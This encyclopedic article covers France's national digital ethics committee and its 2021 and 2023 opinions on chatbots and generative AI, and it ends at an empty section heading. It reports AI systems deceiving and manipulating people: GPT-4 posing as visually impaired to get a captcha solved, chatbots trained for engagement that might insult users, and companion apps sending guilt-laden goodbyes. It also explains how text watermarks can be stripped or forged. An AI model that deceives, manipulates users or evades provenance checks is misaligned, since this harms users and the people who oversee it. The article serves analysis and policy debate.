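# France's national digital ethics committee and its opinions on AI chatbots

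## How the pilot committee was set up and how it worked, 2019 to 2021

France's national digital ethics committee is a public advisory body that studies the ethical questions that computing and artificial intelligence raise and publishes non-binding opinions (*avis*). It began in December 2019 as a pilot, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN). Two of the pilot's nine opinions deal with chatbots. Its members adopted the first, on conversational agents, in September 2021, and the second, on generative AI, in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2024 the government replaced the pilot by decree with a permanent committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN). Although the new committee is called permanent, the decree creates it for five years, according to the *Rapport d'activité* (activity report) for 2023 and 2024 of its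 parent committee, the CCNE.

### The bioethics committee as model

The pilot committee's parent body is the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), France's national bioethics committee, which advises on the life sciences and health. President François Mitterrand set it up in 1983, after the birth of the first French baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and it was the first such committee in any country. It has a president, appointed by the head of state, and 45 unpaid members. Ministers, high courts, research institutes and associations propose most of the members, and five come from the main religious and philosophical traditions. Members do not answer to whoever proposed them, and a separate transparency authority checks their declarations of interests and assets.

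The president of the Republic, the heads of the two chambers of parliament, ministers, universities and public research bodies can formally submit a question to the CCNE, which is called a referral (*saisine*). The committee can also take up a question on its own initiative, which it counts among the guarantees of its independence. A working group then hears outside experts and drafts a text for the full assembly. The assembly can adopt an opinion only if at least half the members take part. If the committee's president calls a vote, a majority of those present decides, and members who disagree can express their own position.

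The CCNE can only advise. Under a law of April 2024, the health minister must consult it before restricting visits to hospitals and care homes in a health emergency, but may act against its advice. The CCNE says some of its opinions have had an "undeniable" effect, including Opinion 126, on opening assisted reproduction to single women and female couples. Its president, the physician Jean-François Delfraissy, attributes such effects largely to the link between opinions, national debates and the work of parliament. Since 2011, the CCNE has been legally required to organise public debates before each revision of the bioethics laws. The pilot committee adopted the CCNE's way of working, but it had no regularly revised digital law to which it could tie its opinions.

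### CERNA, the Villani report and the letter of July 2019

French computer scientists had already copied the CCNE once. In 2010 two public research organisations, the CNRS (all sciences) and Inria (computing), each ran a study of digital ethics, and both concluded that the field should follow a path like that of the life sciences. They decided to share one committee, which opened in 2012 inside Allistene, an alliance of French research bodies in computing. It was called CERNA, short for a commission on the ethics of research in digital science and technology. Max Dauchet, who chaired it for six years, recounts this history in *Pour une éthique du numérique*, edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier (2022). He writes that CERNA found it hard at first to produce opinions because the subjects had a smaller audience and were less clearly defined than they are now.

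CERNA wrote mainly for researchers. Its first report, *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014), addressed roboticists and the institutions above them. One of its three themes was the imitation of living beings and emotional interaction with humans, which is close to what the pilot committee later studied in chatbots. Six of the nineteen CERNA members named in the report later sat on the pilot committee, and the committee's group on conversational agents built directly on CERNA's work on the subject up to 2019.

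In 2018, the mathematician Cédric Villani, then a member of parliament, called for something larger in a report on French AI strategy. He proposed a national advisory committee on the ethics of digital technology and AI, modelled on the CCNE but separate from it. The two committees would issue joint opinions where their fields overlapped. The new committee would coordinate public debate and advise the state on its own choices, such as the use of AI for surveillance or France's position on autonomous weapons. The relevant chapter is available in English on the strategy's website, AI for Humanity, as *Specific Governance of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2018, the CCNE offered in its Opinion 129 to help set up such a committee.

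Prime Minister Édouard Philippe took up the offer in a letter to Delfraissy of 15 July 2019. He asked the CCNE's president to launch a pilot with three tasks: to produce contributions on the ethics of digital technology, to help raise awareness and train people, and to prepare the ground for a lasting body. The letter also named three subjects for the first opinions. The launch statement of 2 December 2019, which the CNPEN reprinted in *Synthèse des contributions* (2020), spelled them out:

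- **Conversational agents** in phones, online services and smart speakers, with questions about the handling of personal data and about agents that try to influence their users.
- **Autonomous vehicles**, where automation competes with human control and where manufacturer, insurer and user share responsibility.
- **Medical diagnosis with AI**, including the risk a doctor runs by not following an algorithm's advice.

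People use all three as drivers, patients or customers. The list did not include the state's own use of AI, which Villani had wanted the committee to examine. The pilot worked under the CCNE's authority, although Villani had wanted a separate body. It had two offices on the CCNE's premises in Paris and used the CCNE's administrative staff. Since 2021 the CCNE's budget has also covered the digital committee's costs. In 2023 that budget was about 1.15 million euros for both committees.

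The full committee met for the first time on 4 December 2019. Its director was to report to the CCNE's president in early 2021, and the CCNE would then recommend what form a permanent committee might take. Germain and two colleagues, all members of the pilot, say it was an experiment from the start.

### Who sat on it

The pilot committee began with 27 members and ended with 26. Claude Kirchner, an emeritus researcher at Inria and a former coordinator of the 2010 study, directed it. Catherine Tessier, who works on robots and the modelling of ethical reasoning at the aerospace research centre ONERA, was deputy director. Five members, including Delfraissy and Kirchner, also sat on the CCNE at some point.

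Going by the biographies the CNPEN published, about a third of the members were researchers in computer science, AI or robotics. Law was the next largest group, with four professors and a retired senior judge of the administrative courts. The committee also included two physicians, an economist, a professor of medical ethics, a physicist-philosopher from the atomic energy commission (CEA), a historian of religions from the armed forces ministry, a member of parliament and the director of a science centre in Grenoble. The members from business were the scientific director of the carmaker Renault, a former head of the French search engine Qwant and the head of the health programme at Jouve, a digital services group.

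The membership was broad, though it leaned towards public research. No member's biography mentions an employer that was building large language models, which would soon dominate the committee's work on chatbots. None mentions a consumer or patients' association either. The CCNE itself gained six seats for associations under the bioethics law of August 2021.

### From referral to published opinion

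The pilot adopted internal rules in November 2020 that were largely similar to those of the CCNE. According to a one-page note by the CNPEN (2022), the committee received a referral or took up a subject itself, formed a working group that could include outsiders, and debated the group's drafts in a monthly meeting of all members. It could also hold public consultations.

The opinion on conversational agents followed this full process. The group had started work by January 2020 under two rapporteurs, the members who lead the drafting: Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist who studies emotion in spoken dialogue with machines, and Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at the CEA. Five other members joined them, and four more people contributed, including the group's secretary and an expert from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. An annex to *Ethical Issues of Conversational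 Agents* (2022), the opinion's English edition, lists three hearings between February and May 2020. The witnesses were a professor at a Bordeaux unit for sleep, addiction and neuropsychiatry, a sociologist who worked partly for the telecoms company Orange, and a team from EasyRecrue, a recruitment software company. They all spoke before OpenAI launched GPT-3, one of the large language models that the finished opinion discusses, so the group had to catch up with the technology by other means.

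In the summer of 2020 the committee opened a public call for contributions, which ran until the end of October. The questionnaire covered twenty themes, each with a short scenario and open questions. One question was whether a chatbot should inform a third party if its user insults it. Around 100 people and institutions replied. The committee chose not to count the answers and spent three working sessions reading and discussing them. That seems the right choice for a small, self-selected group, but it means the consultation informed the members' thinking and did not measure what the French public wanted.

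On 15 September 2021 the members present at the full assembly adopted the text unanimously, 26 months to the day after the Prime Minister's letter. The opinion became public on 9 November, according to *Chatbots en santé*, an article in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The committee worked faster on its later opinion on generative AI. The minister for digital affairs requested it on 20 February 2023, according to the CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), and the members adopted it on 30 June.

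The working group on autonomous vehicles drew more heavily on the industry. It heard from carmakers, transport operators and cities that were running trials, such as Lyon and Rouen. According to the CNPEN's press release *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), the group included two outsiders and kept in regular contact with the government's mission on automated driving.

When the pandemic put France into lockdown, three months after the committee's first meeting, the members decided, without waiting for a referral, to follow the ethical questions raised by the sudden reliance on digital tools. They published the results quickly as watch bulletins (*bulletins de veille*), which point out issues to watch while events are still unfolding. The first, of 7 April 2020, dealt with digital tools for solidarity during the lockdown and with the digital tracking of people. Two more followed by July, one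 on the fight against disinformation and one, written with the CCNE, on telemedicine. The CNPEN acknowledged that ethical reflection normally takes a long time and justified the bulletins by the exceptional situation.

The committee's first formal opinion also came out of the pandemic. Unlike the bulletins, it answered a referral from the ministers for health and digital affairs about the government's own use of digital tools to lift the lockdown, above all contact-tracing apps.

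| No. | Subject | Date | Joint with the CCNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital tools for lifting the lockdown | May 2020 | No |
| 2 | Autonomous vehicles | May 2021 | No |
| 3 | Conversational agents | 15 September 2021 | No |
| 4 | Medical diagnosis and AI | 24 November 2022 | Yes (CCNE Opinion 141) |
| 5 | Health data platforms | 28 February 2023 | Yes (CCNE Opinion 143) |
| 6 | Retroactive name changes in scientific documents | 26 June 2023 | No |
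| 7 | Generative AI | 30 June 2023 | No |
| 8 | Recognition of faces, postures and behaviour | 20 November 2023 | No |
| 9 | Metaverses | 29 February 2024 | No |

The pilot committee addressed the Prime Minister's three subjects in Opinions 2, 3 and 4, the last of which came more than three years after the letter. Inria requested Opinion 6. The committee took up facial recognition on its own initiative and worked on health data platforms with the CCNE. For their two joint opinions, the committees formed joint working groups with one rapporteur from each committee, and the two full committees then voted separately.

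### The CNIL and the AI Act

The pilot committee could not investigate or fine anyone, and its one full-time drafter did not arrive until September 2022. The rules that bind chatbot makers in France come from elsewhere. The CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), which dates from 1978, enforces data protection law. It is an independent authority with a college of 18 members, and ministers cannot oppose its action. Its page *Status & Composition* (2025) lists maximum fines of 20 million euros or, for a company, up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, as well as 303 staff and a budget of 30.2 million euros. The two bodies had people in common, including Gwendal Le Grand, a member of the pilot committee who was also the CNIL's deputy secretary general when a parliamentary inquiry heard him in the 2020–21 session (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M.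 Gwendal Le Grand*).

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a short list of uses, places duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems, and requires that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The pilot committee had sent the Commission its views in 2020, in reply to a consultation on the white paper that preceded the proposal. Its members voted on their opinion on conversational agents five months after the Commission proposed the Act, and they cited the proposal in that opinion.

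## The 2021 opinion on conversational agents

The pilot committee (CNPEN) published its opinion on conversational agents in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Most chatbots on the market then followed scripts written by their developers. The committee expected this to change because companies had begun to build transformers, neural networks that learn regularities from enormous collections of text. It called models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA a real turning point. Its members often wrote about machines that the public could not yet use, and they acknowledged that research on the subject was scarce.

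The opinion sets out thirteen recommendations on the use of chatbots, ten design principles and eleven research questions. Only four of the recommendations name public authorities or the legislator, and most of the others are directed at manufacturers or developers, although the press release, CNPEN's *Agents conversationnels* (2021), presents all thirteen as addressed to public authorities. The committee could not compel anyone, so the recommendations would take effect only if companies chose to follow them or lawmakers adopted them.

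### Who answered the consultation

The committee had sent its questionnaire, in French and English, to universities and companies in France and abroad. It received 96 replies, the last in January 2021. The CNPEN acknowledges that the replies were not representative. Many came from students, teachers and researchers, often in law or computer science, and others from chatbot developers, bankers, consultants and people working in health or justice.

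Respondents split over anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it were human. Some thought people needed it to interact with a chatbot. Others wanted makers to avoid it as far as possible, even by forbidding a chatbot to use the word "I". Developers thought a chatbot would inevitably give wrong information at times, while users blamed its mistakes on bad design.

Respondents widely agreed that chatbots should be open with users and respect their autonomy, for example when a chatbot proposes only one of the fifteen pizzerias in a neighbourhood, possibly because of a commercial deal. People who volunteer to answer an ethics questionnaire probably favour transparency to begin with. The respondents' disagreement over how human a chatbot should seem is more interesting, because many of them were specialists.

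### Why telling users is not enough

The CNPEN bases most of the opinion on the observation that people spontaneously attribute human traits such as thought, will and desire to anything that speaks to them in their own language, whether an oracle, a statue or a machine. The committee calls this projection. Its oldest example from computing is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by reusing the "patient's" phrases. The unconscious tendency to mistake such an exchange for a human conversation is now known as the ELIZA effect.

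Projection is usually a passing illusion, but it can persist, and a manufacturer can strengthen it by giving the chatbot a particular voice or manner of speaking. Telling users that they are talking to a machine helps them recognise the illusion sooner but does not remove it, because some people become emotionally involved with a chatbot even when they know what it is. The committee concludes that "merely informing the user cannot be sufficient to dissolve all the effects".

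In Recommendation 2, the committee says that anyone who talks to a chatbot must be told, clearly and intelligibly, that it is a machine. It goes further in Recommendation 1, asking manufacturers to limit how far they personify chatbots and to warn users of the biases that come with treating them as human. Disclosure was easier to turn into law. California had required it since July 2019 for bots used to sell products or influence voters. French law had no comparable rule in 2021, but the EU later included a broader duty in the AI Act.

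Finally, the committee argues that because a chatbot is not a moral agent, responsibility for what it produces stays with people: the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects the data, and the manufacturer who puts it on the market. How they share it depends on the case, but the committee holds that developers and manufacturers always carry some. Users should never come to regard the chatbot itself as responsible, the committee warns, because uncontrollable new agents that obey no existing norms might then emerge. The committee does not explain how this would happen, but its argument holds without the warning, since a user who blames the chatbot may overlook the company that built it.

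The committee also gives reasons not to apply its own argument too strictly. Chatbots that monitor patients rely on projection to get people to follow medical protocols, so a user can benefit from the illusion. The sentence "I am your doctor" gives a chatbot the authority of a human profession, and the committee finds this use of the pronoun "conceptually troubling", but it considers banning the word in all contexts equally problematic. It advises makers to set limits on anthropomorphism for each application, rather than encourage it freely or try to eliminate it.

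This is sensible, but it leaves Recommendation 1 rather vague. Manufacturers must limit personification but have no test for deciding when they have done so. The argument gives good reason to think that disclosure alone will fail, but not that the least human chatbot is always the best one.

### Nudges, lies and training for engagement

A chatbot that people treat as a person can also influence them. The CNPEN pays particular attention to nudges, which are suggestions that steer people without taking any option away. It imagines a chatbot that refuses to order a fast-food meal because its user has not exercised enough. The developer could program it to claim that the restaurant has run out of supplies or to explain the medical reasons in detail.

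The committee does not condemn every nudge, but asks whether a nudge serves the developer, the user or the community, and considers that hidden deception infringes the user's freedom. Under Recommendation 5, a manufacturer that designs a chatbot to influence behaviour must tell users so, obtain their consent and let them withdraw it at any time. In Recommendation 6, the committee asks manufacturers to try to rule out malicious manipulation and threats by technical means, and to let users flag unwanted expressions so the developer can modify the chatbot.

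Consent is a weak safeguard here, and the committee partly admits it. In an annex on data protection, the members ask whether constant requests for consent make consent a legal fiction. They add that users in a hurry take little interest in how a company handles their data. Those users will presumably also dismiss a notice about nudging without reading it.

The committee holds that moral judgement of a chatbot's lies falls on the manufacturer and the steps it took to limit manipulation, because the chatbot does not understand its own sentences or intend to deceive. The committee also accepts that not all lies are wrong. It raises the case of a patient who asks a chatbot "Do I have cancer?" and leaves open whether the chatbot should refuse to answer and refer the patient to a human.

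The passage on training looks the most far-sighted today. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different replies and learns to favour those that score well on a measure its developers chose. For chatbots, that measure is often engagement, meaning the length of the conversation or signs of interest such as laughter. The committee points out that if users tend to respond to insults, a chatbot trained this way could start insulting them to keep them talking.

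Yet none of the thirteen recommendations or ten design principles sets a limit on training for engagement. The committee only asks for research on better ways to evaluate chatbots. The worry about such training has since become more concrete. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. The messages increased engagement, but the audit does not show that training for engagement produced them.

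### Children, patients and simulated emotion

Children already talk to dolls and stuffed animals, and the CNPEN expects them to become more attached to a toy that answers. In Recommendation 7, it asks public authorities to assess chatbots in toys and regulate them with regard to children's linguistic, emotional and cultural development. In Recommendation 8, it says manufacturers must seek to respect the dignity and autonomy of vulnerable people more generally. Medical chatbots in particular must not invite excessive trust and must make it clear to patients that they are not dealing with a qualified doctor.

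The members also saw benefits. A machine can repeat an instruction to an autistic child many times without losing patience. Some psychiatric patients find it easier to trust a chatbot than a person because they feel it does not judge them. They may reveal more, which helps a doctor who later reads the record but also exposes very private information.

At the time, bad medical advice from chatbots was mostly a future risk. The trade newspaper Le Quotidien du Pharmacien quoted the rapporteur Alexei Grinbaum as saying that health chatbots still worked from decision trees. The newspaper also reported that in 2020 the French start-up Nabla had built a more ambitious medical chatbot on GPT-3, against OpenAI's advice. In tests, the chatbot advised one simulated patient to commit suicide and told another, who described the signs of a pulmonary embolism, to watch a video about stretching.

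Under Design Principle 8, developers should use affective computing, which covers techniques for estimating people's emotions and simulating emotions in software, only where the chatbot's purpose requires it and in proportion to that purpose. The committee again declines to judge the practice in general, because a chatbot that acts sad could worsen one user's depression and relieve another's pain. This principle is easier to apply than the advice on personification, because a developer can at least ask whether a chatbot for train tickets needs to simulate sympathy.

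### Insults

The CNPEN recommends that a chatbot neither return insults nor report them to an authority, and that manufacturers remove insults from the training data (Recommendation 4).

Some respondents had compared a chatbot to a car or a refrigerator and saw nothing immoral in abusing it. Others thought that insulting a chatbot degrades the person who does it. Only the user understands the words, so in a sense the insult comes back to them, and someone who gets used to demeaning a chatbot may start to treat people the same way. The committee leans towards this second view because it believes that people cannot strip language of its human meaning by addressing it to a machine. It cites no evidence that the habit carries over to people. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude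 models, banned sustained and needless cruelty to its models from 12 November 2026 while examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration.

### A dead girlfriend simulated with GPT-3

The projection argument has most force for deadbots, chatbots that imitate the way a dead person spoke or wrote. The CNPEN's main example comes from a 2021 San Francisco Chronicle story about a young Canadian man who used GPT-3 to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. A Californian computer scientist had made this possible, and the man trained the chatbot with her conversational data. He knew that he was talking to a machine, but was struck that it "seemed to perceive emotions" and found the right sentence at the right moment.

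The committee distinguishes this from keeping photographs or recordings, because the chatbot produced sentences that the woman had never said and at most might have said. They still had a real effect on the man. A sentence that sounded wrong could also have hurt him, since he would have had to wonder whether it was an error or meant something.

Recommendation 12 asks developers to respect the dignity of the dead person and protect the mental health of the user. It then lists matters on which someone must define rules. Applied to the Canadian case, they look like this:

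- **Consent.** The woman could no longer give it. The committee distinguishes consent that people give while alive from consent that their heirs give later, and calls the latter problematic because the law does not treat personal data as transferable. French law does let people leave instructions about their data after death, but its authors did not have deadbots in mind.
- **Data.** The man supplied traces of her conversations. Rules would have to settle whether a partner may reuse them for this purpose.
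- **Operating time.** A dead person cannot withdraw consent, so without a legal limit the user alone decides when to stop. The committee mentions a Japanese robot of 2018 that imitated a dead relative for 49 days, the traditional mourning period, and reproduced only words the person had really spoken.
- **Vocabulary and name.** Rules could restrict what the chatbot may produce in her style and whether it may bear her name. The committee does not propose any particular restriction.

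In Recommendation 11, the committee advises legislators to regulate deadbots only after an extensive ethical debate in society. It leaves open whether they should ban deadbots or allow them under certain conditions. Neither kind of rule existed in 2021, but OpenAI restricted the computer scientist's access to GPT-3. A French law would have had little effect on this case anyway, because the user was in Canada and the developer was in California.

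France does not appear to have passed a law specifically on deadbots since then. Waiting for a public debate is reasonable given how deeply the respondents disagreed. Some welcomed deadbots as a way to "cheat" death, while others wanted to prohibit them. But the recommendation doesn't specify when the debate should happen or who should organise it, so developers can keep making deadbots in the meantime.

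### From a call for research to the first trials

The CNPEN worried that daily conversation with a "virtual friend" could create dependency, especially in children, and change how people relate to one another. It had little evidence either way and asked public authorities and companies to pay for research on long-term effects.

In 2024 COMETS, the ethics committee of the research organisation CNRS, took up the subject on its own initiative in *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »*, which uses the term "social robots" broadly enough to include chatbots. COMETS endorses the pilot committee's recommendations but thinks public researchers have paid too little attention to their own part in the problem. Scientists at the CNRS, Inria, the CEA and universities study how to make machines more engaging, for instance by modelling human hesitation and laughter, and companies can build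 the results into products. COMETS wants these researchers to consider the purpose of this work.

This is the closest the French committees' own work comes to criticizing the 2021 opinion, and the criticism is mild. The pilot committee could reply that it wrote "primarily" for computer scientists, as it states in the introduction, although its recommendations mostly name manufacturers. COMETS was hardly an outside critic, since its working group included two members of the pilot committee, Raja Chatila and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. Chatila had also helped prepare the 2021 opinion.

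COMETS recommends ethics training, reflection on the aims of research, large-scale long-term studies, more work across disciplines, and an observatory to collect data on how people use social robots. It supposes that designers are in principle safe from attachment because they know how their machines work. But it also mentions Blake Lemoine, who worked on LaMDA at Google and declared the system sentient, so technical knowledge evidently doesn't protect people completely.

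The following year, a large controlled study of the kind both committees had wanted came from Britain. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the British population. Each participant talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They made these versions by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which let them vary the "dose" of human-like behaviour, such as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience.

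At the first session, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people with warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end their wish for future AI companionship was about 6 points stronger. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. Warm versions produced one more such case than cold ones for every 23 people.

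Warmth made no measurable difference to loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. But the study lasted only four weeks and looked at the general population rather than the vulnerable people who most worried the French committees.

These results support the projection argument quite well. The participants had agreed to take part in a study of AI, so they knew what they were talking to, and human-like behaviour still increased their attachment. It also made them 11 points more inclined to feel that AI seems conscious. The results give some support to Recommendation 1 too, because participants rated the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones, which suggests that manufacturers could limit personification without making a chatbot less useful. But attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, and the warmest one put people off, so a company that only tones down a very warm chatbot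 might increase users' attachment to it.

Other trials make it harder to say how much chatbot use itself contributes to dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for 28 days. Those who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. However, participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

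*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a smaller trial that did include such a group. For three weeks, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

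## The 2023 opinion on generative AI and what EU law took up

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the public the kind of chatbot the pilot committee had expected a year earlier. By January, the Paris university Sciences Po had banned its students from using it. In February 2023, Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, asked the committee to examine the ethics of generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content. The members adopted Opinion 7 just over four months later, which the CNPEN called record time in its press release.

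Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum, who had led the work on the 2021 opinion, were rapporteurs again, joined by the robotics researcher Raja Chatila. The English edition, CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), lists seven people the group heard. Two worked for Google, one co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one came from GENCI, which provides French researchers with supercomputers. The other three were state officials. The list includes nobody from OpenAI and no teachers or writers, although the opinion makes recommendations on education and copyright.

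The opinion contains ten recommendations on design and research, labelled C for *conception*, and twelve on governance, labelled G. Many concern foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that companies can adapt to many uses.

### New subjects since 2021

The committee kept its argument about projection, the human habit of attributing knowledge and feelings to a machine that uses language, but much of the rest of the opinion was new.

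The 2023 opinion devoted a chapter to truth. A language model learns which tokens (words or parts of words) tend to occur together, and nothing in that process checks whether a sentence is true. The committee gives the example of Google's LaMDA, which correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the Moon, then said a few replies later that he had brought back rock samples from it. The committee therefore recommends that designers prefer good-quality training sources (C3) and let users adjust the "temperature", or randomness, of the replies (C10). Adjusting the temperature would probably help less than better sources, because a model at low temperature picks its most likely words, and these can still form a false sentence.

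Large models also sometimes do things that smaller ones cannot and that their designers did not foresee. The committee cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model pretended to be visually impaired so that a person online would solve a captcha (a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out) for it. In C8 it asks designers to study such "emergent" behaviour before release, possibly with an independent "red team" that attacks the model, and to publish the results with the model. A footnote refers to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the models. The committee does not discuss this objection, but its case for testing holds even if the objection is correct, because designers need to know what a model can do whether the ability appeared suddenly or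 gradually.

The members also worried about the dominance of English. Even BLOOM, an open model that a public-private consortium trained on a French supercomputer, had training data that was 30% English and 12.9% French, and the imbalance is far greater in many other models. As a result, a model's replies in French may contain assumptions from English texts. The committee treats this as a research question and asks for comparisons between multilingual models and models trained on a single language (C9).

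The committee opposed a ban on generative AI in education. But it feared that pupils would let a machine do the formulating and rephrasing through which people learn, and it wanted studies of the effects on teaching and on learners' cognitive development before schools introduced these tools (G5). Students around the world were already writing dissertations with generative AI, as the committee acknowledged, so G5 could at most slow official adoption.

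The committee was "convinced" that language models benefit from openness, because outsiders find flaws faster and competition increases. But anyone who can download a model can also misuse it. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of disinformation, until a freely available model matched its performance about six months later. The committee compared this dilemma with biological research that could be used for harm. In G6, it makes open release conditional on explicit evaluation criteria and on the designers' "awareness" of the risks, which any authority would find hard to check.

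The committee dismissed the idea of artificial general intelligence, a machine comparable or superior to humans in every area. By promoting it, the committee wrote, ChatGPT's designers avoided concrete issues in favour of "an unattainable but still fascinating horizon". The committee gave no argument that such a machine was unattainable, and the claim soon looked rash. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and by late 2026 the leading models were stronger still. A mathematics contest tests only one kind of ability, but such fast progress makes it hard to rule out the others. The committee could have made its complaint that such talk draws attention away from present harms without this forecast.

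### How a text watermark works

The opinion's most specific proposal is that designers of foundation models put a watermark in longer texts, to distinguish them from human writing (C6), and that the law require this (G4). The CNPEN argues that if a message contains a fraud, someone must be able to trace its origin, because people, unlike machines, can answer for what they write. Grinbaum and a co-author had already argued for watermarking in a 2022 paper, *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, which the opinion cites.

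The opinion describes the technique in a single sentence and refers readers to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then drawing one. In the Kirchenbauer method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. The division looks random, but the same key and preceding token always produce the same division. The software then slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens before the draw. This makes a favoured token more likely to be drawn when several tokens would do equally well, but changes almost nothing when only one fits.

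Readers notice nothing. A detector with the key repeats the division for each token and counts the favoured ones, without needing the language model itself. It then works out how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of favoured tokens among them, and γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary. Suppose the rule favours half of the vocabulary and the detector finds 130 favoured tokens out of 200. Chance would give about 100, so z = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 texts without a watermark would score that high.

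By the same formula, the method fails on text that is short or heavily rewritten. A 40-token text with the same proportion of favoured tokens (26) has a z of only 1.9, which about one in 25 unmarked texts would reach. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token passage, the count drops to around 115 and z to about 2.1.

The committee wanted watermarks to be robust, so that attackers could not easily erase them, and interoperable, so that the same software could detect them whichever company's model wrote the text. It admitted that these aims are difficult to reconcile. Interoperability would spare a teacher from checking an essay with every company's detector, but it requires the companies to agree on a method, including how they split text into tokens, and to give the detector access to their keys. The more widely a key is shared, the more likely it is to leak. Anyone who has it can replace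 favoured tokens until the surplus disappears, or plant a watermark in a text that a human wrote. Separate secret keys are safer, but each one identifies only one company's output.

Companies have so far taken the second route. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of a Google DeepMind method in which the key and the preceding words replace the random number normally used to pick each word, so the model does not favour any word more than before. Anthropic's key cannot identify text from another company's model. A complete rewrite removes the watermark, and a positive result does not distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. When Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026, it had not yet released a detection tool.

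The committee was right to ask for a legal obligation, because a company risks losing customers if it adds a watermark and its competitors don't. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped an earlier plan for a watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the product less if it had one.

### Filters and the warning against "over-policing"

In C2, the CNPEN tells designers to keep restrictions on models reasonable and proportionate to proven risks, and not to alter the generated language more than necessary, "in particular for regulatory or ideological reasons". The committee noted that companies tune their models with filters and with the preferences of human annotators, who are often poorly paid and may not share the users' culture. It found this process neither transparent nor verified, and observed that some people could see the filters as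 censorship.

Yet in C7 the committee asks suppliers to apply "specific control and filtering mechanisms" so that users project fewer human qualities onto a model. This means altering language because of a risk for which the committee had little evidence at the time. A chatbot that never writes "I feel" might satisfy C7 but break C2, and the committee does not explain how a designer should choose between the two recommendations.

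The published adversarial tests that C8 calls for also work against C2, since a company that must disclose every hateful reply its testers obtained has a reason to filter too much. But the tests could help designers apply C2 by showing which risks are real. C2 would have been easier to follow if the committee had linked it to such tests.

Watermarks change a model's choice of words for a regulatory reason, and critics objected to this when the EU's rules took effect. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports the reply of Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content. She says watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after discussing it with major providers.

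### All foundation models as high-risk?

The AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. A system is normally classed as high-risk because of its use, for instance in recruitment or critical infrastructure. In recommendation G7, the committee asked legislators to include every foundation model and generative system on the market, whatever its use. It made an exception for open-source models released under a non-commercial licence, although their designers would still have to be transparent and evaluate them.

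There is a good argument for regulating foundation models themselves. Thousands of products can be built on one model, so a flaw in it spreads to all of them, and the companies that build the products often cannot inspect how the model was made. The committee hardly develops this argument. Its chapter on truth even supports regulating uses instead, since the committee accepts there that a model's lack of understanding may not matter in a poem but could be disastrous in advice on a critical decision. The CNPEN's press release of 5 July was also softer than the opinion, stating only that the committee "tends" to consider these models high-risk.

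G7 went further than either EU legislator had. The Council, which represents the member states, added a category of "general-purpose" AI systems to the draft in 2022, after hesitating over whether to class them as high-risk. The European Parliament proposed specific duties for foundation models in June 2023, shortly before the committee's vote.

### The French government argues for self-regulation

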